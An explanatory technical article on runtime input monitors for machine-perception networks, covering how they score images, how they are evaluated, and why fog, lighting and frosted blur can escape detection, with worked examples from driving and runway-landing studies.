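# Input monitors for machine perception and why rare weather and lighting can escape them

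## What an input monitor does and the dispute about weather

An input monitor is software that examines the images or other sensor readings going into a neural network and raises an alarm when they look unlike the network's training data. It is one kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks a system while it runs and warns when the system's output may not be safe to use. Engineers want such monitors because neural networks now detect pedestrians in images from car cameras and runways in images from landing aircraft, and a network can return a wrong answer with no sign of error when the weather, the light or the camera changes.

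Researchers disagree about how well input monitors detect unusual weather. In the survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) say that methods which analyse inputs catch obvious anomalies but "struggle with subtler issues, such as rare environmental conditions". Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in another survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024; published in *Computational Intelligence* in 2025). They rate the oldest and simplest input monitors, which apply traditional signal processing to the image, as good at detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting and weather. They think these monitors miss "subtle changes in complex signals", meaning unfamiliar classes of object and familiar objects that look or behave oddly.

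Neither claim has much evidence behind it. Schotschneider and colleagues make theirs in a single sentence of their discussion, without an experiment or a citation. Their review of input monitors describes two methods, one for detecting deliberately manipulated images and one for detecting unfamiliar objects. The developers of those methods tested them on small standard images of things like handwritten digits and clothing. Only one of the sixteen methods in the survey's overview table deals with weather, a 2021 system by Hell and colleagues, and the table lists shifts due to fog and rain among the events it captures, which if anything counts against the general statement.

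Ferreira and colleagues can at least point to a system that finds water droplets in driving images, but they too have not measured how well simple monitors detect weather, and they warn that conflicting results in the literature rule out firm conclusions about which techniques work. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives their side some experimental support. In it, a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics was nearly perfect at detecting changes in how images look. But detecting images that look different from the training data is a different task from detecting images of a kind that appears in the training data a handful of times.

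That difference may explain most of the dispute. Schotschneider and colleagues write about rare conditions, while Ferreira and colleagues write about variations in conditions. A monitor could well catch fog when the training data had none but let it through when the training data had a little. The two surveys also refer to different sets of monitors, one to every method that looks at inputs and the other to signal processing alone. Comparing their claims requires defining some terms that the literature uses loosely.

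### The parts of a monitor

In a car whose forward camera delivers ten images a second, each image goes to a perception network, the neural network that turns pixels into a list of pedestrians and vehicles with a box around each one. The car brakes or steers based on that list. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that the true answer, such as whether a pedestrian really is there, is unavailable at run time, so every monitor has to rely on indirect signs. An input monitor relies on how the image looks.

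The monitor reduces each image to a number, its score. The score can be as plain as average brightness, or it can come out of a second neural network that engineers trained for the purpose. Before the system goes into service, engineers compute the scores of many ordinary images and choose a threshold, the value beyond which the monitor raises an alarm. Cheng and colleagues describe the simplest recipe. They apply it to values inside a network, but the arithmetic is the same for a measurement of the image. Take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the measurement over ordinary data, convert each new value s into

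z = (s − μ) / σ

and raise an alarm whenever z falls outside the range from −3 to 3. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them pass. Suppose that brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, averages 110 over the training images with a standard deviation of 25. An image with a brightness of 150 has a z of 1.6 and passes. An image with a brightness of 200 has a z of 3.6 and sets off the alarm.

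Engineers set the threshold using only ordinary data, since nobody has a representative sample of everything unusual that a car might meet. They choose how many false alarms they will tolerate and must accept whatever share of unusual images the resulting threshold catches. At ten images a second, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images produces a false alarm every two seconds on average during an ordinary drive. Researchers often report results at 95% because a common figure lets them compare methods, but a car could hardly operate with so many false alarms.

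Systems respond to an alarm in different ways. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that issues a warning and hands control to the driver. Ferreira and colleagues object that a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that the other common default, emergency braking, may be unsafe on a highway. Milder responses include slowing down, discarding the prediction for that one image, switching to a backup sensor, or running a dehazing program on the image and trying again. Engineers can also store the flagged images, label them later and retrain the network, but this doesn't help the car at the time of the alarm. The alarm needs to be fast because the car keeps moving after the network's first error. At 30 metres a second, it travels three metres for each image of delay.

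Two other kinds of monitor use the perception network itself. One kind watches the network's internal values. A simple version records the range of each value over the training data and raises an alarm when a new image produces a value outside its range. Such monitors have information about how the network interprets the image, which an input monitor lacks, but they can require a lot of computation, and Ferreira and colleagues report no agreement on which layer of a network to watch. The other kind watches the output, for instance by checking the network's stated confidence or by flagging a pedestrian who appears in one image and vanishes in the next. Confidence is easy to read but often misleading. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing; for around 4,000 of them, it returned some digit with a probability above 0.95.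 An input monitor avoids this problem because it never consults the network. However, two networks trained on the same data can fail on different images, and an input monitor cannot account for that difference.

### Changes in content and changes in appearance

Most writing on the subject starts from the term "out of distribution", which describes an image that does not come from the probability distribution that produced the training data. Researchers split such images by what has changed. In a semantic shift, the content of the scene changes, as when an unfamiliar kind of object appears. In a covariate shift, the kind of content stays the same but its appearance changes because of weather, light or the sensor. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes and gives a driving example of each. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle,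 for a system that has no such category. Its example of covariate shift is deployment at night, where the categories are familiar but performance will probably drop.

Yang and colleagues define the two kinds of shift using P(X, Y), the distribution of images X and labels Y behind the training data. A covariate shift changes P(X) but leaves the set of possible labels the same. A semantic shift changes P(Y), and it also changes P(X) because new kinds of object change the images. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds the usual condition that a covariate shift does not change P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image.

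Researchers use "semantic shift" in different ways. Ferreira and colleagues call unfamiliar classes "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for familiar classes with unfamiliar attributes or in unfamiliar situations. Their examples are an overturned truck, and people in winter clothes when the pedestrian detector was trained in summer. Under either usage, fog, rain and darkness are covariate shifts if they are shifts at all, which is in question for rare weather.

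### Rare, new, and outside the stated domain

A foggy image can be a problem for three different reasons. Fog may be rare, making up only a very small share of the training data. It may be new, and absent from the training data. Or it may lie outside the operational design domain, the written set of conditions in which engineers have decided the system should work, such as daylight without fog. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a component is "specifically designed to function as intended".

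The surveys do not distinguish rare data from out-of-distribution data. Ferreira and colleagues observe that training data contain too few examples of rare conditions, and in the next sentence they class such data as out of distribution. Under the strict definition, this is wrong for any condition that appears in the training set, because the same distribution produced the rare examples and the rest of the training images. A monitor that accepts another such example has therefore made no error under that definition.

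Training data can also fall outside the stated domain. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public set of synthetic runway images against a domain for vision-based landing and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%, lay inside it. The rest broke the limits on the aircraft's position and attitude, and Dario and colleagues removed them before training. A monitor trained on the full set would have learned to accept views that the system was never supposed to handle. The domain also requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the images come with no record of the weather, so the domain monitor in this experiment checked only position and attitude. Dario and colleagues distinguish both the domain and the training data from model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular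 network gives correct answers. Cheng and colleagues remark that engineers often specify the domain incompletely and let the collected data define it, in which case inputs outside the domain become hard to distinguish from inputs that are new.

Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, counted the images in the driving collection BDD100K by weather and time of day. Of 69,863 training images, 130 are labeled "foggy", with 67 taken at night, 48 during the day and 15 at dawn or dusk. That is 0.2%, or one image in about 540, so fog is rare but not new to a network trained on this collection. Even if the manufacturer's domain excludes fog, an input monitor that learned from the same images has 130 foggy ones among its examples of normal input.

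Suppose that car now drives on a stretch of coast where fog covers the road on a third of mornings. The distribution of images has changed, so this is formally a covariate shift. Yet each foggy image may closely resemble images in the training set. Shift is a property of whole distributions, so a monitor that scores one image at a time cannot detect a change in proportions. "Rare" must therefore mean rare in the training data, however often the condition occurs on the road. A condition is dangerous when it is scarce in that data but common where the car drives.

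Whether a car's first snowfall is a new condition depends on the training data. BDD100K has 5,549 snowy training images, about 8% of the total, so a car could drive in snow for the first time after its network and monitor had learned from thousands of comparable images. For a network trained only in a warm city, snow would be new. It would also bring a semantic shift, as Ferreira and colleagues use the term, because people put on heavy coats. Checking the weather against the written rules of the car's domain may or may not catch a new condition. If the manufacturer lists snow as supported but never collects any snowy images, the check will miss the problem, because snow is new to the network but inside the domain.

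Low sun on a wet road is harder to classify as familiar or new if the training data contain low sun on dry roads and wet roads under cloud, but never low sun on wet roads. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, defines a covariate-shifted image as one in which at least one covariate differs from that of every training sample. On that reading, low sun on a wet road is not a shift, because the training data include both low sun and wet roads. It is a new condition if we consider the distribution of whole images, because the combination never occurred and the effect of reflected glare on an image is not the sum of the separate effects of sun and water. This second reading is more useful for safety.

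The choice of reading corresponds to a choice in how to design a monitor. Cheng and colleagues draw two neuron values that normally rise and fall together, so ordinary points form a slanted ellipse. A point can lie well outside the ellipse even though each coordinate is within its usual range. A monitor that checks each value separately accepts such a point, while one that accounts for the correlation rejects it. The same can happen with measurements of an image, such as brightness and contrast.

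Combinations of conditions also become rare quickly. In BDD100K, about 7% of the training images show rain and about 7% show dawn or dusk, but only 328 images, under 0.5%, show both. Only 15 show fog at dawn or dusk. Adding a road type and a dirty lens would soon bring the count to zero. Every image is new if it is described in enough detail, so a claim that monitors miss "rare conditions" means little until someone specifies how finely the conditions are divided.

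### What makes a condition obvious

Schotschneider and colleagues contrast obvious anomalies with subtler ones, and the natural way to read this is by eye: dense fog is obvious, a slight haze is subtle. A monitor has no eye. All that counts is how far a condition moves the score compared with how much the score varies anyway. One can write this as

d = (average score in the condition − average ordinary score) / standard deviation of ordinary scores

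and call a condition obvious to a given monitor when d is large and subtle when d is small. Suppose that higher scores are more alarming, that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images. A condition with a d of 1 then slips past the monitor 74% of the time. At a d of 2 the figure is 36%, and at a d of 3 it is 9%.

Human impressions are a poor guide to d. A passenger notices snow on a street at once, but a monitor that measures only average brightness may not distinguish it from sunlit concrete. Faint sensor noise that no passenger would spot can shift a measure of fine pixel-to-pixel variation by many standard deviations. The denominator of d, which is the measure's ordinary variation, matters as much as the numerator. About 40% of the BDD100K training images were taken at night, so ordinary brightness in that collection already ranges from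 headlights on black asphalt to midday sun, and weather has to change the brightness a great deal to stand out. The same fog could produce a large d in a monitor trained on daytime images and a small d in one trained on the full collection. It could also produce a small d for brightness and a large d for contrast.

Under these definitions, the first half of the claim by Schotschneider and colleagues is nearly true by definition, since an obvious anomaly is one that moves the score a lot. The second half, that rare environmental conditions move the score only a little, is a factual claim that can be tested. Rarity alone doesn't guarantee it. A condition could make up 0.2% of the training data and still score far outside the usual range, depending on how the monitor models ordinary input.

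### How researchers grade a monitor

Research papers mostly use two measures of how well a monitor separates unusual images from ordinary ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual image gets a higher (more alarming) score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If three ordinary images score 2, 4 and 8 and two unusual images score 7 and 9, the unusual image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less relevant to use in a car, where someone has to choose a threshold.

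The other measure is the miss rate at 95% acceptance, the share of unusual images that the monitor lets through when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. Papers call it FPR95, short for false positive rate. Yang and colleagues, like many others in this field, count ordinary images as the positives, so an unusual image that gets through is a false positive. Ferreira and colleagues count unusual images as the positives and list the share caught, which is one minus the miss rate. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many unusual images. In the bell-curve example, a condition with a d of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92 but a miss rate of 36%.

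Neither measure accounts for whether the perception network was right. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three that do in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their general form, these compare how safely and how usefully a system behaves over time with and without the monitor. Dario and colleagues reduce them to shares of all the images in a test set. Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected its prediction. Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted its prediction. Availability cost is the share on which the network was right but the monitor rejected its prediction.

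Invented counts for 1,000 test images, 100 of them foggy, show how the measures relate:

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 820 | 40 | 35 | 5 | 900 |
| Foggy images | 25 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 100 |
| All images | 845 | 65 | 50 | 40 | 1,000 |

The monitor accepts 855 of the 900 ordinary images (95%) and 40 of the 100 foggy ones, so its miss rate at 95% acceptance is 40%. It catches 40 errors in the 1,000 images, a safety gain of 0.04. The residual hazard is 0.05 and the availability cost is 0.065. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate without a monitor, here 0.09. Dividing the safety gain by that error rate gives the share of errors caught, 44%.

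Suppose engineers now improve the monitor so that it rejects every foggy image but otherwise behaves as before. The miss rate drops from 40% to zero, but the safety gain rises only from 0.04 to 0.055, because 35 of the 50 errors the monitor had let through were on ordinary images. The availability cost rises to 0.09, because the network had been right on half of the foggy images. A monitor that detects fog perfectly can therefore still be a mediocre safety device. Guerin and colleagues similarly point out that grading a monitor on whether it rejects altered images, regardless of whether the network got them right, assumes that every ordinary image is safe and every altered one dangerous.

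Scoring a monitor image by image can make it look better than it is. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles, and damaged the camera images in twelve ways, including smoke, rain and sun flare. Their monitor combined an input check, which raised an alarm when contrast fell below a threshold, with a check for implausible jumps in the detected boxes. Any alarm stopped the car. The monitor did well when scored image by image over 53 runs, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then measured accidents and driving time instead. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of those. It also cut the time the car spent moving by 80%. Each run lasted up to 220 images and the first alarm ended the drive, so even a small share of false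 alarms was enough to leave the car stopped in the road.

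## Checking simple image measurements

The simplest input monitors use a short program to compute a few numbers from an image, such as how bright it is and how many edges it contains. They raise an alarm if any of these numbers falls outside its usual range in the training images. Such a monitor needs no second neural network, and an engineer can see which measurement set off an alarm.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one at the German Aerospace Center for a drone standing in for an air taxi. A camera on the drone looks down at the landing pad while a neural network searches the images for people, and the pilot must abort the landing if anyone is there. Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on machine perception about what to measure and settled on four properties, each scaled to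 run from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by 255. Extreme values suggest underexposure or overexposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
- Entropy describes how widely the pixels spread over the 256 possible grey values. It stands in for contrast, which has no standard measure.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels that differ clearly from their neighbours. The program applies a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes in grey value, and counts the pixels where the response is at least 25.

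The formula for entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i. The program divides H by 8, its value when all 256 greys are equally common. A uniformly grey image scores 0. An image that is half black and half white has an H of 1 and so scores only 0.125, even though its contrast could not be higher, which makes entropy an imperfect substitute.

Torens and colleagues then fit a beta distribution to the training values of each measurement. A beta distribution covers only values between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1), where a and b can skew the curve towards either end. This suits a measurement like edge amount, whose values can cluster near zero, where a bell curve would assign some probability to impossible negative values. Finally, the engineers pick quantiles as cut-offs, such as the lowest and highest 1%, and distrust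 any image beyond them because the training data contained too few like it. A stricter cut-off should improve the remaining predictions but leaves fewer of them.

In the earlier brightness example, the average is 0.43 on this scale and the standard deviation is 0.10. The matching beta curve has parameters a ≈ 10.6 and b ≈ 14. Cutting 1% off each end leaves an allowed range of roughly 0.22 to 0.66.

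Using one range per measurement works best when the training values cluster around a single peak. If a driving dataset has many dark night images and many bright daytime images, the brightness range has to cover both groups. The monitor will then also accept an image whose brightness falls between them, where there are few training images.

Torens and colleagues tested their measurements in October 2022, in twelve flights over an airfield with mannequins in place of people. Before the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same with and without the tape, so a monitor using only those three measurements would probably have missed it. Edge amount never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly.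 The team flew in daylight and good weather, so the flights tested the measurements with a damaged lens but not in fog.

The choice of measurements therefore matters, and expert interviews are only one way to make it. *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection* (Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger, 2025) describes a more systematic way to select low-level image properties. It reports that a monitor using the selected properties made a perception network safer by filtering out images outside the network's operational design domain or model scope.

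### The runway experiment on clean images

Dario and colleagues ran a harder test of the same four measurements in their study of aircraft landing. Their perception network, YOLOv5-n, is a small version of a widely used object detector and draws a box around the runway. They tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five other runways. The test set contains 2,212 images of another 79 runways, with one runway in each image.

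A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. One missed runway or one stray box made the network's whole prediction for an image wrong. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the clean test images.

Dario and colleagues compared the input monitor with two others. The domain monitor, described earlier, checks the aircraft's position and attitude. The internal-value monitor checks whether values in the last layer before the network's output fall within ranges taken only from correct detections in training.

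| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal-value | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Domain and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Domain and internal-value | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Input and internal-value | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

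Each monitor alone catches roughly a fifth of the network's errors, but they differ in how many correct predictions they reject. The input monitor rejects 19.1% of the clean images, and the network was wrong on 21% of those. Rejecting images at random would give 20.2%, so the input monitor has almost no ability to pick out the network's mistakes on clean images. The network was wrong on 38% of the images that the internal-value monitor rejects.

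Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gains come close to the sum of the separate ones. All three together catch 48% of the errors, much more than any one of them alone. But three monitors with these catch rates and completely unrelated alarms would catch about 51%, so the result shows little more than that the monitors aren't redundant. Using all three also makes the system discard a correct prediction on 31% of all images, and Dario and colleagues themselves consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical systems.

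### Fog, noise and blur

A second experiment used test images corrupted with a method from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The method applies fifteen types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ordinary labeled photographs. The labels remain valid, so researchers can measure the drop in a network's accuracy without collecting new pictures.

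Dario and colleagues used five of the fifteen types, each at a small, medium and large severity. Gaussian noise imitates a sensor in low light, defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, frosted blur imitates the view through frosted glass, and brightness imitates changes in daylight. For fog, the program generates a random cloud-like pattern for each image and lays it over the scene. None of these effects changes the aircraft's recorded position, so the domain monitor cannot respond to them, and Dario and colleagues tested only the other two monitors.

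The next table gives the input monitor's results as percentages, calculated from their figures. Each cell lists the results for small, medium and large severity, in that order.

| Corruption | Predictions that were wrong | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Fog | 24 / 26 / 29 | 37 / 76 / 96 | 41 / 79 / 94 |
| Gaussian noise | 32 / 60 / 82 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
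| Brightness | 28 / 45 / 61 | 85 / 99 / 100 | 80 / 98 / 100 |
| Defocus blur | 25 / 42 / 62 | 30 / 100 / 100 | 35 / 100 / 100 |
| Frosted blur | 27 / 39 / 41 | 19 / 16 / 70 | 20 / 22 / 73 |

The monitor catches a much larger share of errors as fog gets denser. In small fog, its safety gain is 0.089 out of an error rate of 0.242, so it misses nearly two in three errors. In medium fog it catches 0.199 out of 0.261, and in large fog 0.281 out of 0.293. Testing only the lightest or only the densest fog would therefore give a misleading picture of how well the monitor handles fog in general.

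The availability cost of fog also rises with severity, from 0.311 to 0.587 and then 0.666. Even in the densest fog, the network classified 71% of the images correctly, but the monitor rejected nearly all of those answers. At each severity, it rejected correct and wrong predictions at about the same rate, as expected of a monitor that does not use the network. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because they consider such corruptions relatively rare in practice. Whether it is acceptable depends on where the system operates. It is reasonable for an aircraft that can fall back on other landing aids, but much less so for a car on a foggy coast.

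These results support Ferreira and colleagues' view that simple monitors detect changes in weather and lighting if the change is large. However, the training images are renderings of clear scenes, so fog was a new condition here. Dario and colleagues did not test what happens when a small share of the training images are foggy, the case that worries Schotschneider and colleagues.

Lee, Schätzle and colleagues also report good results for an image-quality monitor, this one for farm machinery, in *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (2025). It classified 1,592 clear, dirty, foggy, raindrop-covered and overexposed images as safe or unsafe with 97.6% to 98.9% accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide poor performance in one condition, or in mild cases of every condition.

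The input monitor performs best on Gaussian noise. It catches every error, even at the small severity, because random speckle adds fine detail almost everywhere in the image. The internal-value monitor, which was more discriminating on clean images, catches only 12% of the errors under small noise and 6% under medium and large noise. This is probably because it examines the values behind the boxes that the network draws. If noise prevents the network from finding any runway, there is no box to examine, so the monitor raises no alarm.

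### The blind spot for frosted blur

Medium frosted blur nearly doubles the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the input monitor's alarm rate barely changes, from 19.1% on clean images to 19.4% on blurred ones. In the terms used earlier, d is close to zero for all four measurements. The alarms on blurred images seem to be the same kind of false alarm that the monitor raises on clean images, and they occur slightly more often on correct predictions than on wrong ones.

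At medium severity, the two kinds of blur do similar harm to the network, which is wrong on 42% of the defocused images and 39% of the frosted ones. Yet the monitor rejects every defocused image.

The way the corruption works suggests why. The standard program for frosted blur smooths the image slightly, swaps pixels with others nearby, and smooths it again. Swapping pixels has no effect on brightness, saturation or entropy, since none of the three depends on where a pixel is. Even shuffling all the pixels of a runway image into static would leave these measurements unchanged. Only edge amount depends on position. Smoothing removes edges and swapping creates new ones, so at small and medium severity the two effects may roughly cancel out. This is an inference, because Dario and colleagues report only the combined result of the four ranges, not the values of each measurement.

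Under medium frosted blur, adding the internal-value monitor to the input monitor nearly doubles the share of errors caught, to 29%, but the two together still miss an error on more than a quarter of all images.

Medium frosted blur escapes detection because it changes the image in ways the monitor doesn't measure. Some weather could escape for the same reason. Drops of water on a lens, for instance, distort small patches of the scene but might barely change the averages for the whole image.

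### Why one clean image in five sets off an alarm

An alarm rate of 19.1% on clean images is surprisingly high. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example of the cut-off. If each of the four ranges excluded 1% of ordinary images, and the measurements were independent, the monitor would reject

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

of them. If each range excluded 1% at both ends, or 2% in total, the figure would be 7.8%. Dependence between the measurements cannot explain the gap, because four ranges that exclude 2% each can never exclude more than 8% together.

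Images outside the operational design domain seem to raise the input monitor's alarm rate only slightly. Dario and colleagues removed such images from the training set but left them in the test set, where the domain monitor rejects 20.5% of the images. Strange viewing angles in these images could produce strange measurements. But the domain and input monitors together reject 34.9% of the clean images, so the input monitor must reject 14.4% that the domain monitor accepts. That is 18% of the images inside the domain, which is only about one percentage point below the input monitor's alarm rate for all clean images.

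New runways are a better explanation. The ranges come from 22 runways, and the test images show 79 others. The images come from the dataset introduced in *LARD* (2023), which deliberately mixes urban and rural airports and different times of day. A runway in a desert or a dense city could easily have a brightness or amount of edges that none of the 22 had. If this happened, the monitor was partly detecting unfamiliar scenery and treating it like bad weather.

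The actual cut-off may also have been stricter than the example. Four independent ranges that each exclude 5% of images would together reject 18.5%, which is close to the observed rate, even if new runways caused no extra rejections. Poorly fitting beta curves could also have contributed.

Whatever the cause, engineers can reduce the problem by setting the ranges on images that were not used in training. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* for a monitor that uses a network's internal values. They set its threshold on clean validation images to achieve a chosen rate of false alarms, and they warn that the threshold may need resetting if the camera changes. For the runway monitor, the validation images would have to come from many more than five runways. Wider ranges would also make the monitor miss thin fog more often, because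 more of the foggy images would fall inside them.

### Separate ranges and joint ranges

For simplicity, Dario and colleagues check each measurement separately. This misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, like the points outside the slanted ellipse that Cheng and colleagues draw.

Detailed scenes tend to have high entropy and many edges, while plain scenes tend to have little of either. Suppose entropy and edge amount have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, and let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations each is from its average. If the values follow bell curves, cutting off 1% at each end gives an allowed range from −2.33 to 2.33. An out-of-focus picture of a busy scene still contains a wide spread of greys, so its entropy is high, with a z₁ of 1.5. Its edges have faded, so its z₂ is −1.5. Both values are well within range, so the image passes.

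A joint model considers how the measurements vary together. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for correlation. With two measurements and a correlation of ρ, its square is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the out-of-focus picture, D² is 22.5. Only 1% of ordinary images would have a D² above 9.2, and about one in 77,000 would reach 22.5, so the joint model rejects the picture. An image with both values at +1.5 has a D² of 2.5 and passes.

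The joint model can also avoid false alarms. An extremely detailed scene with both values at +2.4 falls outside both separate ranges, but the joint model accepts it because its D² is 6.4. An image with very high entropy should also have many edges.

The European aviation safety agency's guidance, in a definition quoted by Torens and colleagues, also allows the permitted range of one operating parameter to depend on the value of another. A monitor could, for example, accept low saturation in a dark image and reject it in a bright one.

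Joint models also have limits. The Mahalanobis distance treats the training images as a single oval cloud, so separate clusters for day and night cause much the same problem as they do for a single range. Combining the measurements also cannot recover information that none of them contains. A joint model might catch medium frosted blur if the blur reduces edge amount a little while entropy stays the same, but it will miss the blur if all four measurements stay unchanged. Neither Torens and colleagues nor Dario and colleagues report a comparison of the two approaches.

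### Synthetic fog and real fog

A program generated the fog in the runway experiment, and such programs greatly simplify real fog. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts standard corruption benchmarks, whose fog approximates scattering or lowers contrast on a fixed schedule, with physical simulations, where the effect depends on distance, density and visibility.

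Distance matters especially in landing. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. Visibility of one kilometre means that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance. In such fog, 74% remains at 100 metres, but practically none remains at 5.5 kilometres, the far end of the approach that Dario and colleagues consider, so a runway there would be invisible. Yet their network found the runway correctly in 71% of the images with the densest synthetic fog. Real fog would probably cause many more errors, so rejecting foggy images would discard fewer correct results than the experiment suggests.

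In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the networks' accuracy on synthetic corruptions with their accuracy on photographs of real bad weather and darkness. Averaged over all fifteen corruptions, the correlation across networks was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The correlation between accuracy under the brightness corruption and accuracy at night was 0.27, perhaps partly because the standard program makes images lighter. All these figures concern the accuracy of perception networks, and a monitor's alarms on synthetic corruptions could be a better or worse guide to its alarms in real weather.

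Comparing a monitor's simple measurements on synthetic and real fog takes less work than repeating the whole experiment in real fog. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for networks that count people in crowds, calibrates its synthetic rain and snow against real photographs. It uses two appearance statistics for each kind of weather and requires every synthetic severity to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. Agreement on a few statistics does not guarantee that a network will respond to real and synthetic weather in the same way. But if synthetic fog reproduced the joint distribution of brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount in real fog, a monitor that measures only those four values would raise alarms at the same rate on both.

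## Checking how well an image can be reconstructed

Three of the four measurements in the runway monitor ignore where pixels are, which is probably why it failed to detect frosted blur. A reconstruction monitor uses the whole arrangement of pixels. It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and then rebuilds the image from the code alone. Engineers train the network on ordinary images to make the rebuilt versions as close to the originals as possible. The code is much too short to hold every pixel, so the network can rebuild images well only by using regularities in the training images, such as dark road at the bottom and bright sky at the top. It should do poorly on an image that lacks these regularities, so the monitor uses the rebuilding error as its score.

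The usual error is the mean squared difference between the two images:

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where xᵢ is one of the n pixel values in the original and x̂ᵢ is the matching value in the rebuilt image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the rebuilt image is off by 0.1 everywhere, e is 0.01.

A variational autoencoder assigns each image a range of possible codes. For every number in the code, the first half of the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the second half rebuilds the image from a code drawn at random from that range. Training minimises

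rebuilding error + β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z | x) is the distribution of codes z for image x, p(z) is a fixed bell curve, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first departs from the second. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps the codes of the training images close together, so that codes near the centre tend to produce plausible images. The same model can help estimate how probable an image is, but many monitors use only its rebuilding error.

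### Early versions on vehicles and robots

In the early 1990s, a small neural network called ALVINN steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* describes how Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one for each pixel, and trained the network to steer and rebuild its input at the same time. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove up to half a mile.

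Pomerleau's score was 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the original and rebuilt pixels. He tested it on a quarter-mile stretch where a one-lane path widened into a two-lane street that the network had not learned to handle. The score had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. The vehicle slowed down when the score was high, and it also ran several networks side by side, each trained for a different kind of road, and steered with the one that rebuilt the image best.

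This method used the same internal values to steer and to rebuild the image, so it is a hybrid of an input monitor and an internal-value monitor. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, separated the two tasks. Their robot used one network to navigate and an autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar surroundings, where it switched to a cautious default behaviour. In familiar surroundings, it could travel 50% faster than the default allowed.

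### SelfOracle

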